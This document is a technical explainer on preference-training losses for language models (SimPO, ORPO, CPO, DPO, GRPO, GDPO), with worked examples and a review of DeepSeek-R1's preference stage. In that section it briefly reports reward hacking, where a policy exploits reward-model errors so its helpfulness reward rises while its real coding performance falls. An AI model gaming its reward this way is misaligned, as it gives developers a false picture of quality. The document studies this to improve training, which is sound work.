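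The reasons for dropping the penalty apply mainly to tasks with checkable answers. DAPO argues that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it started. Liu and colleagues point out that a rule for checking final answers works equally well however much the policy has changed, while a reward model does not. By that argument, a developer who applies GRPO to human preferences should keep the reference policy. MiniMax did not follow this argument strictly. It trained on a mix of checkable problems and 25,000 general tasks scored by a reward model, and the team had to watch for answers that grew longer only because the reward model scored them higher, and recalibrate the reward model when this happened.

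## How SimPO, ORPO and similar losses do without a reference policy

If the reference policy gave both answers in a pair the same probability, the two denominators in DPO's loss would cancel. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, start from this case. Write $L(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the total log-probability that the policy gives an answer. DPO's loss then shrinks to

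$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta L(y_w) - \beta L(y_l)\big)$$

*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) proves that preference training without a reference policy is equivalent to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied instead of penalising it for moving away from a reference.

This bare loss handles length badly. Every extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below 1. At an average log-probability of −1 per token, a 50-token answer has a total log-probability of −50 and a 100-token answer has −100. If the longer answer is preferred, training has to inflate its token probabilities to make up the difference of 50. If the shorter one is preferred, the loss at $\beta = 0.1$ is only 0.007 before training starts, so the pair has almost no effect on the policy. DPO mostly avoids this because the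 reference policy's totals differ by a similar amount, and subtracting them removes most of the gap.

SimPO replaces each answer's total log-probability with its average per token and adds a margin. ORPO, CPO (the method of Xu and colleagues), SLiC-HF and RRHF add a term that trains the policy to imitate a good answer. ORPO and RRHF also use per-token averages.

### SimPO's average and margin

Let $\ell(y) = L(y)/|y|$ be an answer's average log-probability per token. SimPO uses $\beta \ell(y)$ as the reward and subtracts a margin $\gamma$ inside the Bradley-Terry formula:

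$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \ell(y_w) - \beta \ell(y_l) - \gamma\big)$$

The margin is soft, because the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two rewards widens beyond $\gamma$. When the rewards differ by exactly $\gamma$, the loss is $\log 2$, the same as DPO's loss at the start of training. Both rewards contain the factor $\beta$, so the margin equals a gap of $\gamma/\beta$ in average log-probability. At $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$ the gap is 0.5, which makes a typical token of the preferred answer about 1.6 times as likely as one of the rejected answer.

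Meng and colleagues tested SimPO's length averaging and its margin by removing each in turn. They used AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with its own, and reported win rates corrected for the judge's bias towards long answers. For a model trained from the base version of Mistral-7B, the win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9% without the averaging and to 16.8% without the margin. For the instruction-tuned version, it fell from 32.1% to 19.1% without the averaging and to 30.9% without the margin. The margin could hardly have mattered much for the instruction-tuned version, since the best value they had found for it was only 0.3.

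Without averaging, the models produced long, repetitive text. The average log-probability of held-out answers also correlated more strongly with their length, with a rank correlation of 0.82, against 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. However, *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a win rate of 30.5% for SimPO without averaging on Mistral-7B-Instruct, far above the 19.1% that Meng and colleagues found. Tuning may explain the difference. Total log-probabilities are often hundreds of times larger than per-token averages, so a $\beta$ that suits averages is much too large for totals.

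A larger margin $\gamma$ isn't always better. As Meng and colleagues raised it, the policy ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but its win rate rose and then fell, and the preferred answers became less likely.

Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*, doubt that $\gamma$ works as a margin, because adding a margin to ordinary DPO made the results steadily worse. They see it as a stand-in for the missing reference policy. SimPO's loss equals that of DPO with averaged log-probabilities when the reference policy favours the preferred answer by the same amount in every pair. A real reference policy favours it by different amounts, and sometimes favours the rejected answer, so on this view SimPO replaces a value that varies from pair to pair with a constant.

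### DPO's reward and the likelihood of an answer

Meng and colleagues also argue that DPO trains the wrong quantity. Its implied reward measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, but only the policy is used to generate answers. For example, the reference policy might give two 100-token answers average log-probabilities of −1.3 per token for the preferred one and −1.0 for the rejected one. If training moves these to −1.25 and −1.05, DPO's loss at $\beta = 0.1$ falls from 0.69 to 0.31 and its implied reward ranks the pair correctly, but the rejected answer is still more likely under the policy. After DPO training on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, the preferred answer was less likely per token in about half of the training pairs. SimPO uses the policy's average log-probability as its reward, so ranking answers by reward always matches ranking them by per-token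 likelihood.

DPO was never meant to guarantee the ranking that this measurement tests. The optimal policy under the KL-penalised objective only reweights the reference policy's odds, so if the reference policy strongly favoured the rejected answer, the optimal policy may still favour it. Average log-probability also doesn't strictly guide generation. It ranks candidates in beam search, which keeps several partial answers and picks the best, but for AlpacaEval 2 Meng and colleagues sampled one token at a time, which doesn't involve comparing finished answers.

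Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, argue that SimPO's average log-probability also fails to match generation, because it weights every token equally even though the first tokens are the most uncertain and influence everything after them. They took 1,000 UltraFeedback pairs, cut the answers off at various points, had a model finish them, and scored the results with a reward model. The difference in quality between the paired answers appeared early and then levelled off.

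Their remedy is to cut the longer answer in each pair to the length of the shorter one, which gives the opening tokens more weight. This raised the scores of both DPO and SimPO in most tests. Answers of equal length need no length correction, so SimPO's gain lends some support to the idea that early tokens should count for more.

### The losses with an imitation term

An imitation term is the usual supervised fine-tuning loss, the negative log-probability of an answer the policy should copy. It keeps the policy near good text, which is part of what a KL penalty does, but needs no second network. RRHF and SLiC-HF, both from 2023, were simpler alternatives to PPO rather than modifications of DPO.

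| Method | Preference term | Imitation term |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | $-\log \sigma(\beta \ell(y_w) - \beta \ell(y_l) - \gamma)$ | none |
| ORPO | $-\lambda \log \sigma(\log \text{odds}(y_w) - \log \text{odds}(y_l))$ | $-\ell(y_w)$ |
| CPO | $-\log \sigma(\beta L(y_w) - \beta L(y_l))$ | $-L(y_w)$ |
| SLiC-HF | $\max(0,\; \delta - L(y_w) + L(y_l))$ | $-\lambda L(y^*)$ |
| RRHF | $\max(0,\; \ell(y_l) - \ell(y_w))$ | $-L(y_w)$ |

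*RRHF* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) can rank more than two answers to a prompt, which may come from the model itself, other models or people. It sums the preference term over every pair of answers, penalising only pairs that the policy has in the wrong order. It also trains the policy to imitate the answer with the highest reward. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues left out the margins used in an earlier ranking method because tuning them took time and the results were good without them.

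SLiC-HF's term includes a margin, $\delta$. Unlike SimPO's loss, the term drops to exactly zero once the preferred answer leads by $\delta$. The imitated answer $y^*$ need not belong to the pair. In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) tried both an example from supervised fine-tuning and the best-ranked of several samples from the model, and found little difference. They also report that an earlier version with a KL penalty performed about as well as the version with imitation.

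CPO adds an imitation term to the bare loss from the start of this section. Xu and colleagues designed it for machine translation, where they found that human reference translations were often worse than a good model's output. Imitation alone would therefore limit the policy to the quality of its examples, and the preference term trains it to avoid adequate but flawed translations.

The CPO paper also proves that the preference loss without a reference policy is an upper bound, up to a constant, on a DPO loss, so lowering it limits how high that DPO loss can be. But the proof assumes an ideal reference policy that matches the distribution of preferred answers. Ordinary DPO uses the fine-tuned model from before preference training as its reference, and the theorem doesn't show that CPO approximates this version of DPO.

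*ORPO* reports an experiment that shows why imitation needs a companion. When the researchers fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on preferred answers only, the rejected answers became likelier too, since both kinds were dialogue in much the same style. ORPO's second term counteracts this. With $P(y) = e^{\ell(y)}$, the geometric mean of the token probabilities, it uses the odds

$$\text{odds}(y) = \frac{P(y)}{1 - P(y)}$$

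and its weight $\lambda$ was between 0.1 and 0.25 in the main experiments. The researchers chose odds over plain probabilities because a given pair of probabilities produces a larger difference in log odds. The loss can then fall without pushing the rejected answer's tokens down so hard, which matters for a model that is still learning the style of the data.

ORPO's use of odds instead of probability makes a practical difference only because it averages log-probabilities over tokens. A whole answer's true probability is so close to zero that its odds and its probability are practically equal. *RainbowPO* shows that when the two answers' averages are close, the log odds ratio is roughly $\ell(y_w) - \ell(y_l)$ multiplied by $1/(1 - P(y_l))$. ORPO's preference term is therefore close to SimPO's with no margin and with a $\beta$ that varies from pair to pair.

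ORPO can start from a model with no earlier fine-tuning, which saves a training stage, but Meng and colleagues got better results when they started from a fine-tuned model.

### One pair under three losses

Suppose the preferred answer has 50 tokens at an average log-probability of −1.0, and the rejected one has 100 tokens at −1.1. Their total log-probabilities are −50 and −110. Under the reference policy, the totals are −52 and −108.

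For DPO, the log-probability of the preferred answer is 2 higher than under the reference policy, and that of the rejected answer is 2 lower. At $\beta = 0.1$ the implied rewards differ by 0.4, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.4) = 0.51$. SimPO does not use the reference policy. At $\beta = 2$ its rewards are −2.0 and −2.2. The difference of 0.2 is 0.8 below a margin of 1, so the loss is $-\log \sigma(-0.8) = 1.17$. For ORPO, the mean token probabilities are 0.37 and 0.33, and the odds are 0.58 and 0.50. The log odds ratio is 0.15, so the odds-ratio term is 0.62. At $\lambda = 0.1$ this adds only 0.06 to an imitation term of 1.0.

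The three values are on different scales, so their sizes say little about which method would learn most from the pair. The gradients are more informative. The table gives the derivative of each loss with respect to the log-probability of a single token, which is the strength of the push on that token:

| Loss | Push up on each preferred token | Push down on each rejected token |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.040 | 0.040 |
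| SimPO, $\beta = 2$, $\gamma = 1$ | 0.028 | 0.014 |
| ORPO, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 0.021 | 0.0007 |

DPO gives every token the same weight, so the rejected answer, which is twice as long, gets twice the total weight. The factor that scales DPO's updates has already fallen from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.40. SimPO divides by length, so the two answers get equal total weight. Its factor is 0.69 because the policy is still well short of the margin, and it will stay above 0.5 until the gap in average log-probability grows from 0.1 to 0.5. With ORPO, imitation of the preferred answer accounts for 93% of the update on that answer's tokens, and the probabilities of the rejected tokens barely change.

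In this example, the other three methods train almost entirely on their imitation terms. RRHF's preference term is zero because the preferred answer already scores higher, SLiC-HF's is zero at $\delta = 1$, and CPO's is 0.002 at $\beta = 0.1$. If the lengths are swapped, so that the preferred answer has 100 tokens and the rejected one 50, with the same per-token averages, CPO's term rises to 4.5 and SLiC-HF's to 46, while the SimPO, ORPO and RRHF terms don't change.

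### Memory and computing time

For each pair, DPO runs both answers through the policy and the reference policy, which takes four forward passes. A reference-free loss needs two. This usually saves much less than half the memory and processing time, although Xu and colleagues say that DPO takes twice as much of both. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with eight H100 processors, Meng and colleagues found that SimPO took about 20% less time and about 10% less memory than a standard DPO implementation.

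By rough arithmetic, dropping the reference policy removes about a quarter of the computation. Both models need a forward pass, but only the policy needs a backward pass, which computes the gradients and takes about as much computation as two forward passes. At 16 bytes per parameter for a model in training and two for a frozen copy, dropping the reference also removes about a ninth of the memory for the models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the saving at 70 to 140 gigabytes for a 70-billion-parameter model, which is a lot of memory but a small part of what full training of such a model needs. The claim that a reference policy doubles memory is closer to the truth when a developer trains only a few added weights, as Xu and colleagues did with 0.1% of the parameters. Most of the policy is then frozen too, so the second copy takes up nearly as much space as the first.

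The memory saving disappears if a developer computes the reference policy's outputs in advance, though Meng and colleagues say this was not standard practice when they wrote.

### The price in settings to tune

DPO has one setting of its own, $\beta$, and SimPO has two, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. Meng and colleagues tried three values of $\beta$ for DPO, and two of $\beta$ and six of $\gamma$ for SimPO. They also tried four learning rates for each method. The best values varied a good deal between models. The ratio $\gamma/\beta$, which expresses the margin as a gap in average log-probability, was 0.8 for the base version of Mistral-7B, 0.12 for the instruction-tuned version, and 0.5 and 0.56 for the two Llama 3 models.

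Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, explain why good values are hard to predict. $\beta$ determines which pairs affect training, although most researchers treat it only as a scale factor. With no margin, a pair whose preferred answer leads by 0.5 in average log-probability has a gradient weight of 0.38 at $\beta = 5$ but only 0.07 at $\beta = 10$, so the larger value practically filters the pair out. If the preferred answer trails by 0.5, the same change raises the weight from 4.6 to 9.9. A developer can't adjust the scale without also changing the filtering, and the best compromise depends on how many pairs of each kind the dataset contains. The filtering is slight in the range that Meng and colleagues recommend, where the first pair's weight is 0.54 at $\beta = 2.0$ and 0.56 at $\beta = 2.5$.

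The right $\gamma$ depends on how much the two answers in a pair differ. If two 100-token answers differ in only five tokens, and the policy gives the shared tokens the same probabilities in both, an average log-probability gap of 0.5 per token has to come entirely from those five. Each would need a gap of 10, or a probability ratio of about 22,000. Such a pair needs a much smaller margin than two unrelated answers do.

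Fan and colleagues varied the margin $\gamma$ on Pythia-2.8B. On pairs of similar quality, with $\beta = 2$, cutting $\gamma$ from 6 to 1 raised the win rate from 3% to 49%. On pairs with a clear difference, with $\beta = 10$, the same cut changed it only from 31% to 30%. They conclude that $\gamma$ matters more for close pairs, but $\beta$ also differed between the two groups. A margin of 6 requires a gap of 3 per token at $\beta = 2$ and only 0.6 at $\beta = 10$, so the target was much stricter for the close pairs. The results are better evidence that $\beta$ and $\gamma$ have to be tuned together.

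Their own loss, ξ-DPO, replaces both settings with one. It measures the lead of the preferred answer relative to the size of the two averages,

$$m = \frac{\ell(y_w) - \ell(y_l)}{|\ell(y_w) + \ell(y_l)|}$$

and penalises the squared shortfall of $m$ from a target $\xi$. Any factor $\beta$ would cancel from the fraction, and $m$ always lies between −1 and 1. Pairs that have passed the target get almost no gradient. This detail is crucial: when Fan and colleagues let the loss pull such pairs back towards the target, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 57.5% to 21.7%.

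A developer sets $\xi$ by computing $m$ for every pair with the untrained policy and taking a high percentile. Fan and colleagues use the 95th for datasets in which a strong reward model chose between close answers, and the 99.9th for datasets from a weaker one. The resulting targets on four datasets ranged from 0.28 to 0.9. The pair in the worked example has $m = 0.05$, so it would still push the policy under any of them. Within each type of dataset, moving the percentile between 90 and 95, or between 97 and 99.9, changed the win rate by only about one point. However, the developer still has to decide which type a dataset belongs to, and the tests do not show what happens if that decision is wrong.

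## How human preferences reach each method

Suppose a labeller prefers answer A to answer B for a question about cooking rice. DPO, SimPO and ORPO train on this pair directly. GRPO needs a score for every answer the policy has just sampled, and those answers almost certainly don't include A or B.

The usual remedy is to train a reward model on the pair, as PPO-based training does. This also shifts the scores of answers that resemble A and B, so the reward model can score new answers about cooking rice. The policy therefore learns from predictions of the labeller's judgement on answers that nobody has compared, including any errors in those predictions.

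A developer can also skip the reward model and have another language model judge the sampled answers. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026), a survey of how developers build preference data, notes that such judges can score answers or compare them. They tend to favour long answers, answers from their own model family, and whichever answer comes first. With an off-the-shelf judge, the rice labeller's opinion has no effect, and human preferences matter only as far as the judge learned them in its own training. The same is true of DPO when a judge model labels the pairs.

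### What normalisation does to the strength of a preference

The strength of a preference can be measured only over many judgements. If 52 of 100 people choose A over B, DPO's loss on those 100 labels is lowest when A's implied reward exceeds B's by $\log(52/48) = 0.08$. If 99 choose A, the best gap is 4.6. SimPO adds its margin to both gaps, so at $\gamma = 1$ they become 1.08 and 5.6. When each pair has only one label, the data give no direct information about strength, and both losses keep falling as the gap grows.

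A reward model fitted to the same votes would also learn gaps of 0.08 and 4.6, but GRPO's normalisation then removes the difference in size. Take two groups of four answers. In one, the scores are nearly tied at 2.10, 2.00, 1.95 and 1.95. In the other they are 7, 2, −0.5 and −0.5. By the Bradley-Terry formula, people would choose the best answer over the runner-up 52% of the time in the near-tie and 99% of the time in the other group. GRPO gives both groups the same advantages:

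| Calculation | Near-tie: 2.10, 2.00, 1.95, 1.95 | Clear preference: 7, 2, −0.5, −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.63, 0, −0.82, −0.82 | 1.63, 0, −0.82, −0.82 |
| Subtract the group's mean only | 0.10, 0, −0.05, −0.05 | 5, 0, −2.5, −2.5 |
| Subtract the group's mean, divide by the standard deviation of all eight scores | 0.05, 0, −0.02, −0.02 | 2.31, 0, −1.15, −1.15 |

Each reward's deviation from the mean is 50 times as large in the clear group as in the near-tie, but so is the standard deviation, so dividing one by the other gives the same advantages in both groups. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, point out that in a group of two, the advantages depend only on the sign of the difference between the rewards.

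Dividing by the group's standard deviation is sometimes useful. It stops a few prompts with widely spread scores from dominating a batch, and it lets a developer switch to a reward model with a different scale without retuning the learning rate. It also keeps updates large late in training, when all the policy's answers are good and differ only slightly. But these small score differences must reflect real differences in quality. If the reward model overrates the runner-up by 0.1, the runner-up's advantage rises from 0 to only 0.02 in the clear group, but from 0 to 1.00 in the near-tie, the same as the best answer's.

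Normalisation also changes the effect of a KL penalty. Under the objective that PPO and DPO share, a small difference in reward moves the policy only slightly away from the reference policy. In GRPO, the penalty is balanced against the normalised advantage instead of the raw reward, so a small difference can move the policy as far as a large one.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, used a variant of GRPO to train models to recommend films, books and music in reply to Reddit requests that several people had answered. One reward for a title was the share of those people who had named it. If only one of the eight sampled lists contains a title that anyone named, that title earns the same advantage whether one of 40 people named it or all 40 did.

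With this reward, a run on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model diverged, and its KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47. A 2-billion-parameter Qwen model trained normally with the same reward once the researchers controlled the length of the lists. On that model, dividing by each group's standard deviation worked better than dividing by the batch's. Li and colleagues therefore call the inflated single vote a worst case rather than a typical outcome. Their votes were real opinions, though, rather than a reward model's estimates.

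### Judges that compare answers within a group

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) report that reward scores for text-to-image models kept rising during GRPO training while the images got worse, becoming oversaturated under one reward model and unnaturally dark under another. They blame near-ties, where the reward models gave similar images almost identical scores and normalisation turned the tiny gaps into what they call an "illusory advantage".

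To fix this, they have a judge model compare every pair of images in the group. Each image's reward is its win rate, the share of its comparisons that it wins, and GRPO normalises these rewards as usual. The change reduced the visible defects and raised the overall score by 5.84% on the researchers' own benchmark, which another AI model grades.

Win rates still don't show how much better one answer is than another. Four answers with a consistent order have win rates of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, which give advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, whether the answers differ slightly or enormously. The method helps if the judge can pick the better of two similar answers more reliably than a reward model can score them separately, which Wang, Li and colleagues argue is usually so. If the judge is only guessing, the noise remains. In a group with an even number of answers and a winner in every pair,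 the win rates cannot all be equal, so some answers get a positive advantage even when all of them are equally good. The method also needs more judgements, because a group of eight requires 28 comparisons but only eight separate scores.

### When users want different things

People who disagree about an answer may have different tastes. On film data, Li and colleagues found that when GRPO scored a list against the titles one randomly chosen person had named, the choice of person accounted for 85% of the variance in the advantages. They got better results by counting a title as a hit if anyone had named it. Across ten combinations of model and dataset, this method reached the baseline's final validation score in 25% to 53% of the steps.

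Pooling suits a model that cannot know whose taste will decide. If the prompt describes the user, a developer may want to keep the differences. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, a paper from Apple, sort users into clusters and compare each reward with the history of the user's cluster $p$:

$$\tilde{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu_p}{\sigma_p}$$

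where $\mu_p$ and $\sigma_p$ are the running mean and standard deviation of all rewards so far for that cluster. Suppose a hard-to-please cluster has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and four new answers earn 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4. Ordinary GRPO gives them advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. Personalized GRPO gives +1, +1, +0.5 and +0.5, because all four beat what these users usually get. The gap between the better and worse answers also shrinks from 2 to 0.5, so a small difference in reward now counts as small.

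Wang, Peters and colleagues argue that ordinary GRPO favours majority tastes because it treats rewards from different users as interchangeable. But the answers in a GRPO group all respond to one prompt for one user, so a group does not mix tastes. In their worked example, clusters have success rates of 10%, 50% and 90%, and GRPO updates the policy most strongly for the 50% cluster. If all the prompts in a cluster are equally hard, however, the cluster's reward history, which their method uses, has the same mean and standard deviation as a large group of answers, so both methods give the same advantages. The methods differ when prompts within a cluster vary in difficulty or in the spread of their rewards.

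The main test used MovieLens-1M, a set of film ratings, with users grouped into ten clusters by age, sex and occupation. The model had to pick the film that a user watched next from four candidates. In one comparison on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, Personalized GRPO was right 65.8% of the time and ordinary GRPO 63.8%. In a separate comparison that included other personalisation methods, Personalized GRPO scored 75.7% and ordinary GRPO 71.9%, and the gap between the best-served and worst-served clusters was slightly smaller with Personalized GRPO, at 11.3 points against 12.5. Assigning users to clusters at random removed the gain, which suggests that the clusters reflected real differences in taste.

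On three text-generation datasets, Personalized GRPO's output usually overlapped more with the reference texts, and a judge model preferred it in every cluster on the two datasets with judge evaluations. None of these experiments trained on human comparisons. The rewards came from correct choices or from similarity to an existing text, so the results provide little evidence of how well the method works with a noisy reward model.

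### DeepSeek-R1's preference stage

DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek released in 2025, finished its training with a GRPO stage that combined verifiable rewards with learned preferences. The preferences behind its helpfulness reward came from an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, which judged each pair of answers four times, with the order randomised (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, *Nature*). DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs in which the average score difference exceeded 1, and kept the preferred and rejected answers comparable in length overall. A separate safety reward model learned from 106,000 prompts with answers marked "safe" or "unsafe" rather than from comparisons.

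The filter left near-ties out of the helpfulness reward model's training, so these are the cases the model was least trained to score. GRPO's normalisation still gives near-ties among the sampled answers full weight.

The last GRPO stage ran for 1,700 steps, but general prompts and preference rewards entered only in the last 400. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the longer version of the paper with its supplement, lists 66,000 helpfulness prompts and 12,000 safety prompts for reinforcement learning. The first GRPO stage used 32 questions per step, and the last stage kept most of the first stage's settings. If it also used 32 questions per step, 400 steps covered 12,800 questions, so the policy trained on at most a sixth of the 78,000 general prompts.

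The paper writes the reward as a sum of reasoning, general and language terms, but the reasoning and general terms apply to different prompts. A mathematics answer gets a rule-based score for correctness and format. An answer to a general prompt gets a score from either the helpfulness or the safety model, plus a format reward. Both kinds of answer also get a reward for staying in the right language. Normalisation helps with this mixture because it puts advantages from 0-or-1 checks and from reward-model scores on the same scale.

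DeepSeek kept the preference phase short because longer training on the reward model's scores could lead to *reward hacking*, in which the policy exploits errors in the reward. The supplement shows a run in which the helpfulness reward rose while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell.

Over the whole last stage, the model's win rate rose from 62.1% to 87.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 75.6% to 92.3% on Arena-Hard, a similar test with harder prompts. The stage also included reasoning prompts, so the preference rewards may not account for all the gain. DeepSeek-V3 had labelled the reward model's training pairs using Arena-Hard's prompt format, which makes that benchmark a favourable test for the model. The result shows that GRPO can raise scores from judge models when it trains on another judge model's preferences, but such scores are weaker evidence than approval from people.

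### Adding several rewards together

Developers often want an answer to be helpful, safe and short at once, and the simplest approach is to add the rewards and normalise the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, shows that this can hide how much reward an answer earned. Suppose two answers are scored on two pass-or-fail checks and one answer fails both. The other gets an advantage of +1 whether it passes one check or both. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves more generally that GRPO cannot distinguish combinations of rewards with the same weighted sum.

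A reward's influence also depends on how much it varies. *Decomposer* (2026) notes that a widely varying reward can dominate the total, whatever weight the developer intended. If helpfulness scores within a group have a standard deviation of 2 and safety scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, a typical difference in safety changes the advantage by only about 0.1. In R1's last stage, the influence of the format and language rewards on general prompts likewise depended on how widely the reward model's scores varied.

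Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO) normalises each reward within the group before adding them, then rescales the totals across the batch. In the example above, passing one check gives an advantage of +1 before rescaling, and passing both gives +2. GDPO also gives rarer successes a larger advantage. If two of four answers pass only check 1, one passes only check 2 and one passes neither, GRPO gives all three answers that pass a check +0.58. Before rescaling, GDPO gives +0.42 to the answers that pass check 1 and +0.73 to the one that passes check 2.

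Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. Averaged over five runs, GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct format, against 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. GRPO without division by the standard deviation reached 29.3% accuracy but 0% correct format, probably because the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1. When all the answers in a group tie on correctness, the division makes the advantage from a small difference in format as large as one from a difference in correctness. Amplifying small differences was useful here because the format check was reliable.

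GDPO, by contrast, can amplify noise in unreliable scores because it normalises each reward separately. If four answers are almost equally safe, the noise in their safety scores counts as much as a clear difference in helpfulness. These experiments used automatic checks as rewards, so they did not test this risk. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) adds that separate normalisation still weights the rewards implicitly, so conflicting preferences continue to pull the policy in different directions.

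A developer can instead make one reward conditional on another. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a reward for short answers. Cutting that reward's weight by a quarter or a half had little effect on length. They then gave the length reward only to correct answers. Accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7% with GDPO and from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO. The share of answers over the length limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3% with GDPO and from 2.1% to 29.2% with GRPO.

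## What has been proved about GRPO

Dividing rewards by their standard deviation changes what GRPO maximises. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derived the exact form of this change for right-or-wrong rewards, using a simplified GRPO without clipping, a KL penalty or division by answer length.

### The arcsine objective

Let $p$ be the chance that the policy answers a question correctly. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the reward $R$ has mean $p$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The gradient of $p$ is an average over sampled answers:

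$$\nabla p = \mathbb{E}\big[(R - p)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Subtracting $p$ from the reward leaves this average unchanged, because probabilities sum to one and $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$ therefore averages to zero. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation. In a group so large that its mean and standard deviation match the true ones, the average update becomes

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\big)$$

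because the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ with respect to $p$ is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. GRPO thus maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over the questions instead of the average of $p$. Under this objective, raising a question's success rate from 50% to 60% is worth 0.20, while going from 0 to 10%, or from 90% to 100%, is worth 0.64.

Davis and Recht place other algorithms in the same family. Each maximises some increasing function of $p$, and the slope of that function is the weight that a small gain in $p$ receives:

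| What the algorithm does | Function it maximises | Weight at p = 5% | Weight at p = 50% | Weight at p = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracts the mean only | $p$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Also divides by the standard deviation (GRPO) | $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ | 4.6 | 2 | 4.6 |
| Divides by the variance instead | $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | 21 | 4 | 21 |
| Samples until it has enough right answers, then imitates them | $\log p$ | 20 | 2 | 1.1 |

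For the version that subtracts only the mean, as Dr. GRPO does, *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) shows that the average update is exactly $\frac{G-1}{G}\nabla p$, so the objective is again the plain success rate $p$.

A large weight does not mean a large update. The weight multiplies $\nabla p$, which is small when a policy nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* proves that a group with $k$ right answers produces the update

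$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$$

where $\bar{s}_+$ and $\bar{s}_-$ are the average gradients of the log-probability over the right and the wrong answers. The factor in front is the group's standard deviation, so evenly split groups still push hardest. The same paper applied its formulas to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with success rates measured on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In very large groups, problems solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time would account for 24.7% of the total update with the division and 13.9% without it.

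The effect is much weaker in small groups. A lone right answer among $G$ has an advantage of $\sqrt{G-1}$, and in Davis and Recht's exact formula for finite groups, no question's weight exceeds this value. With eight answers, the weight is 2.5 at a 5% success rate and 1.9 at 50%, compared with 4.6 and 2 in the table. In groups of two or three, the weight is the same at every success rate, so GRPO maximises the plain success rate. The small constant that implementations add to the denominator also brings the objective closer to $p$.

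Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer the arcsine to $p$ itself. With a single question, maximising any increasing function of $p$ is equivalent to maximising $p$. With many questions, a model flexible enough to solve them all has the same best policy under every function in the table. The choice matters when training stops before reaching that policy, or when progress on one question reduces progress on another, and both are common in practice.

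*Three Operations on One Number* illustrates the effect with a simulation of 6,000 artificial questions, each with a single adjustable parameter, trained with a group size of eight. After 150 steps, the average success rate on the hardest quarter of the questions was 99% with GRPO and 88% with Dr. GRPO. However, the standard deviation of a right-or-wrong reward is never above 0.5, so GRPO's division by it at least doubles every update. Unless the learning rate compensated for this, larger steps explain part of GRPO's lead.

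None of this carries over to a learned reward. The derivation works because the mean of a right-or-wrong reward determines its standard deviation. Reward-model scores with the same mean can have very different standard deviations, so GRPO on preference data has no such function of the average reward to maximise.

### Where GRPO settles with a reference policy

Vojnovic and Yun studied *stationary policies*, where GRPO would stop changing the model. Their analysis includes the KL penalty and allows any kind of reward, so it applies to preference data.

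GRPO's penalty is $q - \log q - 1$, where $q$ is the reference policy's probability divided by the current one's. On average, this penalty equals the standard KL divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, but the gradients differ because GRPO computes its gradient on answers it has already sampled and leaves out the fact that a changed policy would sample different ones. The result is the gradient of $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, with the two policies swapped. Vojnovic and Yun call this the reverse KL divergence, though many other writers use that name for the standard direction.

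The swap matters most for answers that training has made much likelier. If the policy gives an answer 1,000 times as often as the reference policy did, the standard penalty pushes its probability down with a strength of $\beta \log 1000 = 6.9\beta$, which keeps growing as the answer becomes likelier. The strength of GRPO's penalty is $(1-q)\beta = 0.999\beta$ and can never exceed $\beta$. Normalised advantages are usually around 1 in size, so at $\beta = 0.04$ GRPO's penalty does little to hold back a favoured answer. It does strongly resist pushing an answer's probability close to zero, because $q$ then becomes very large.

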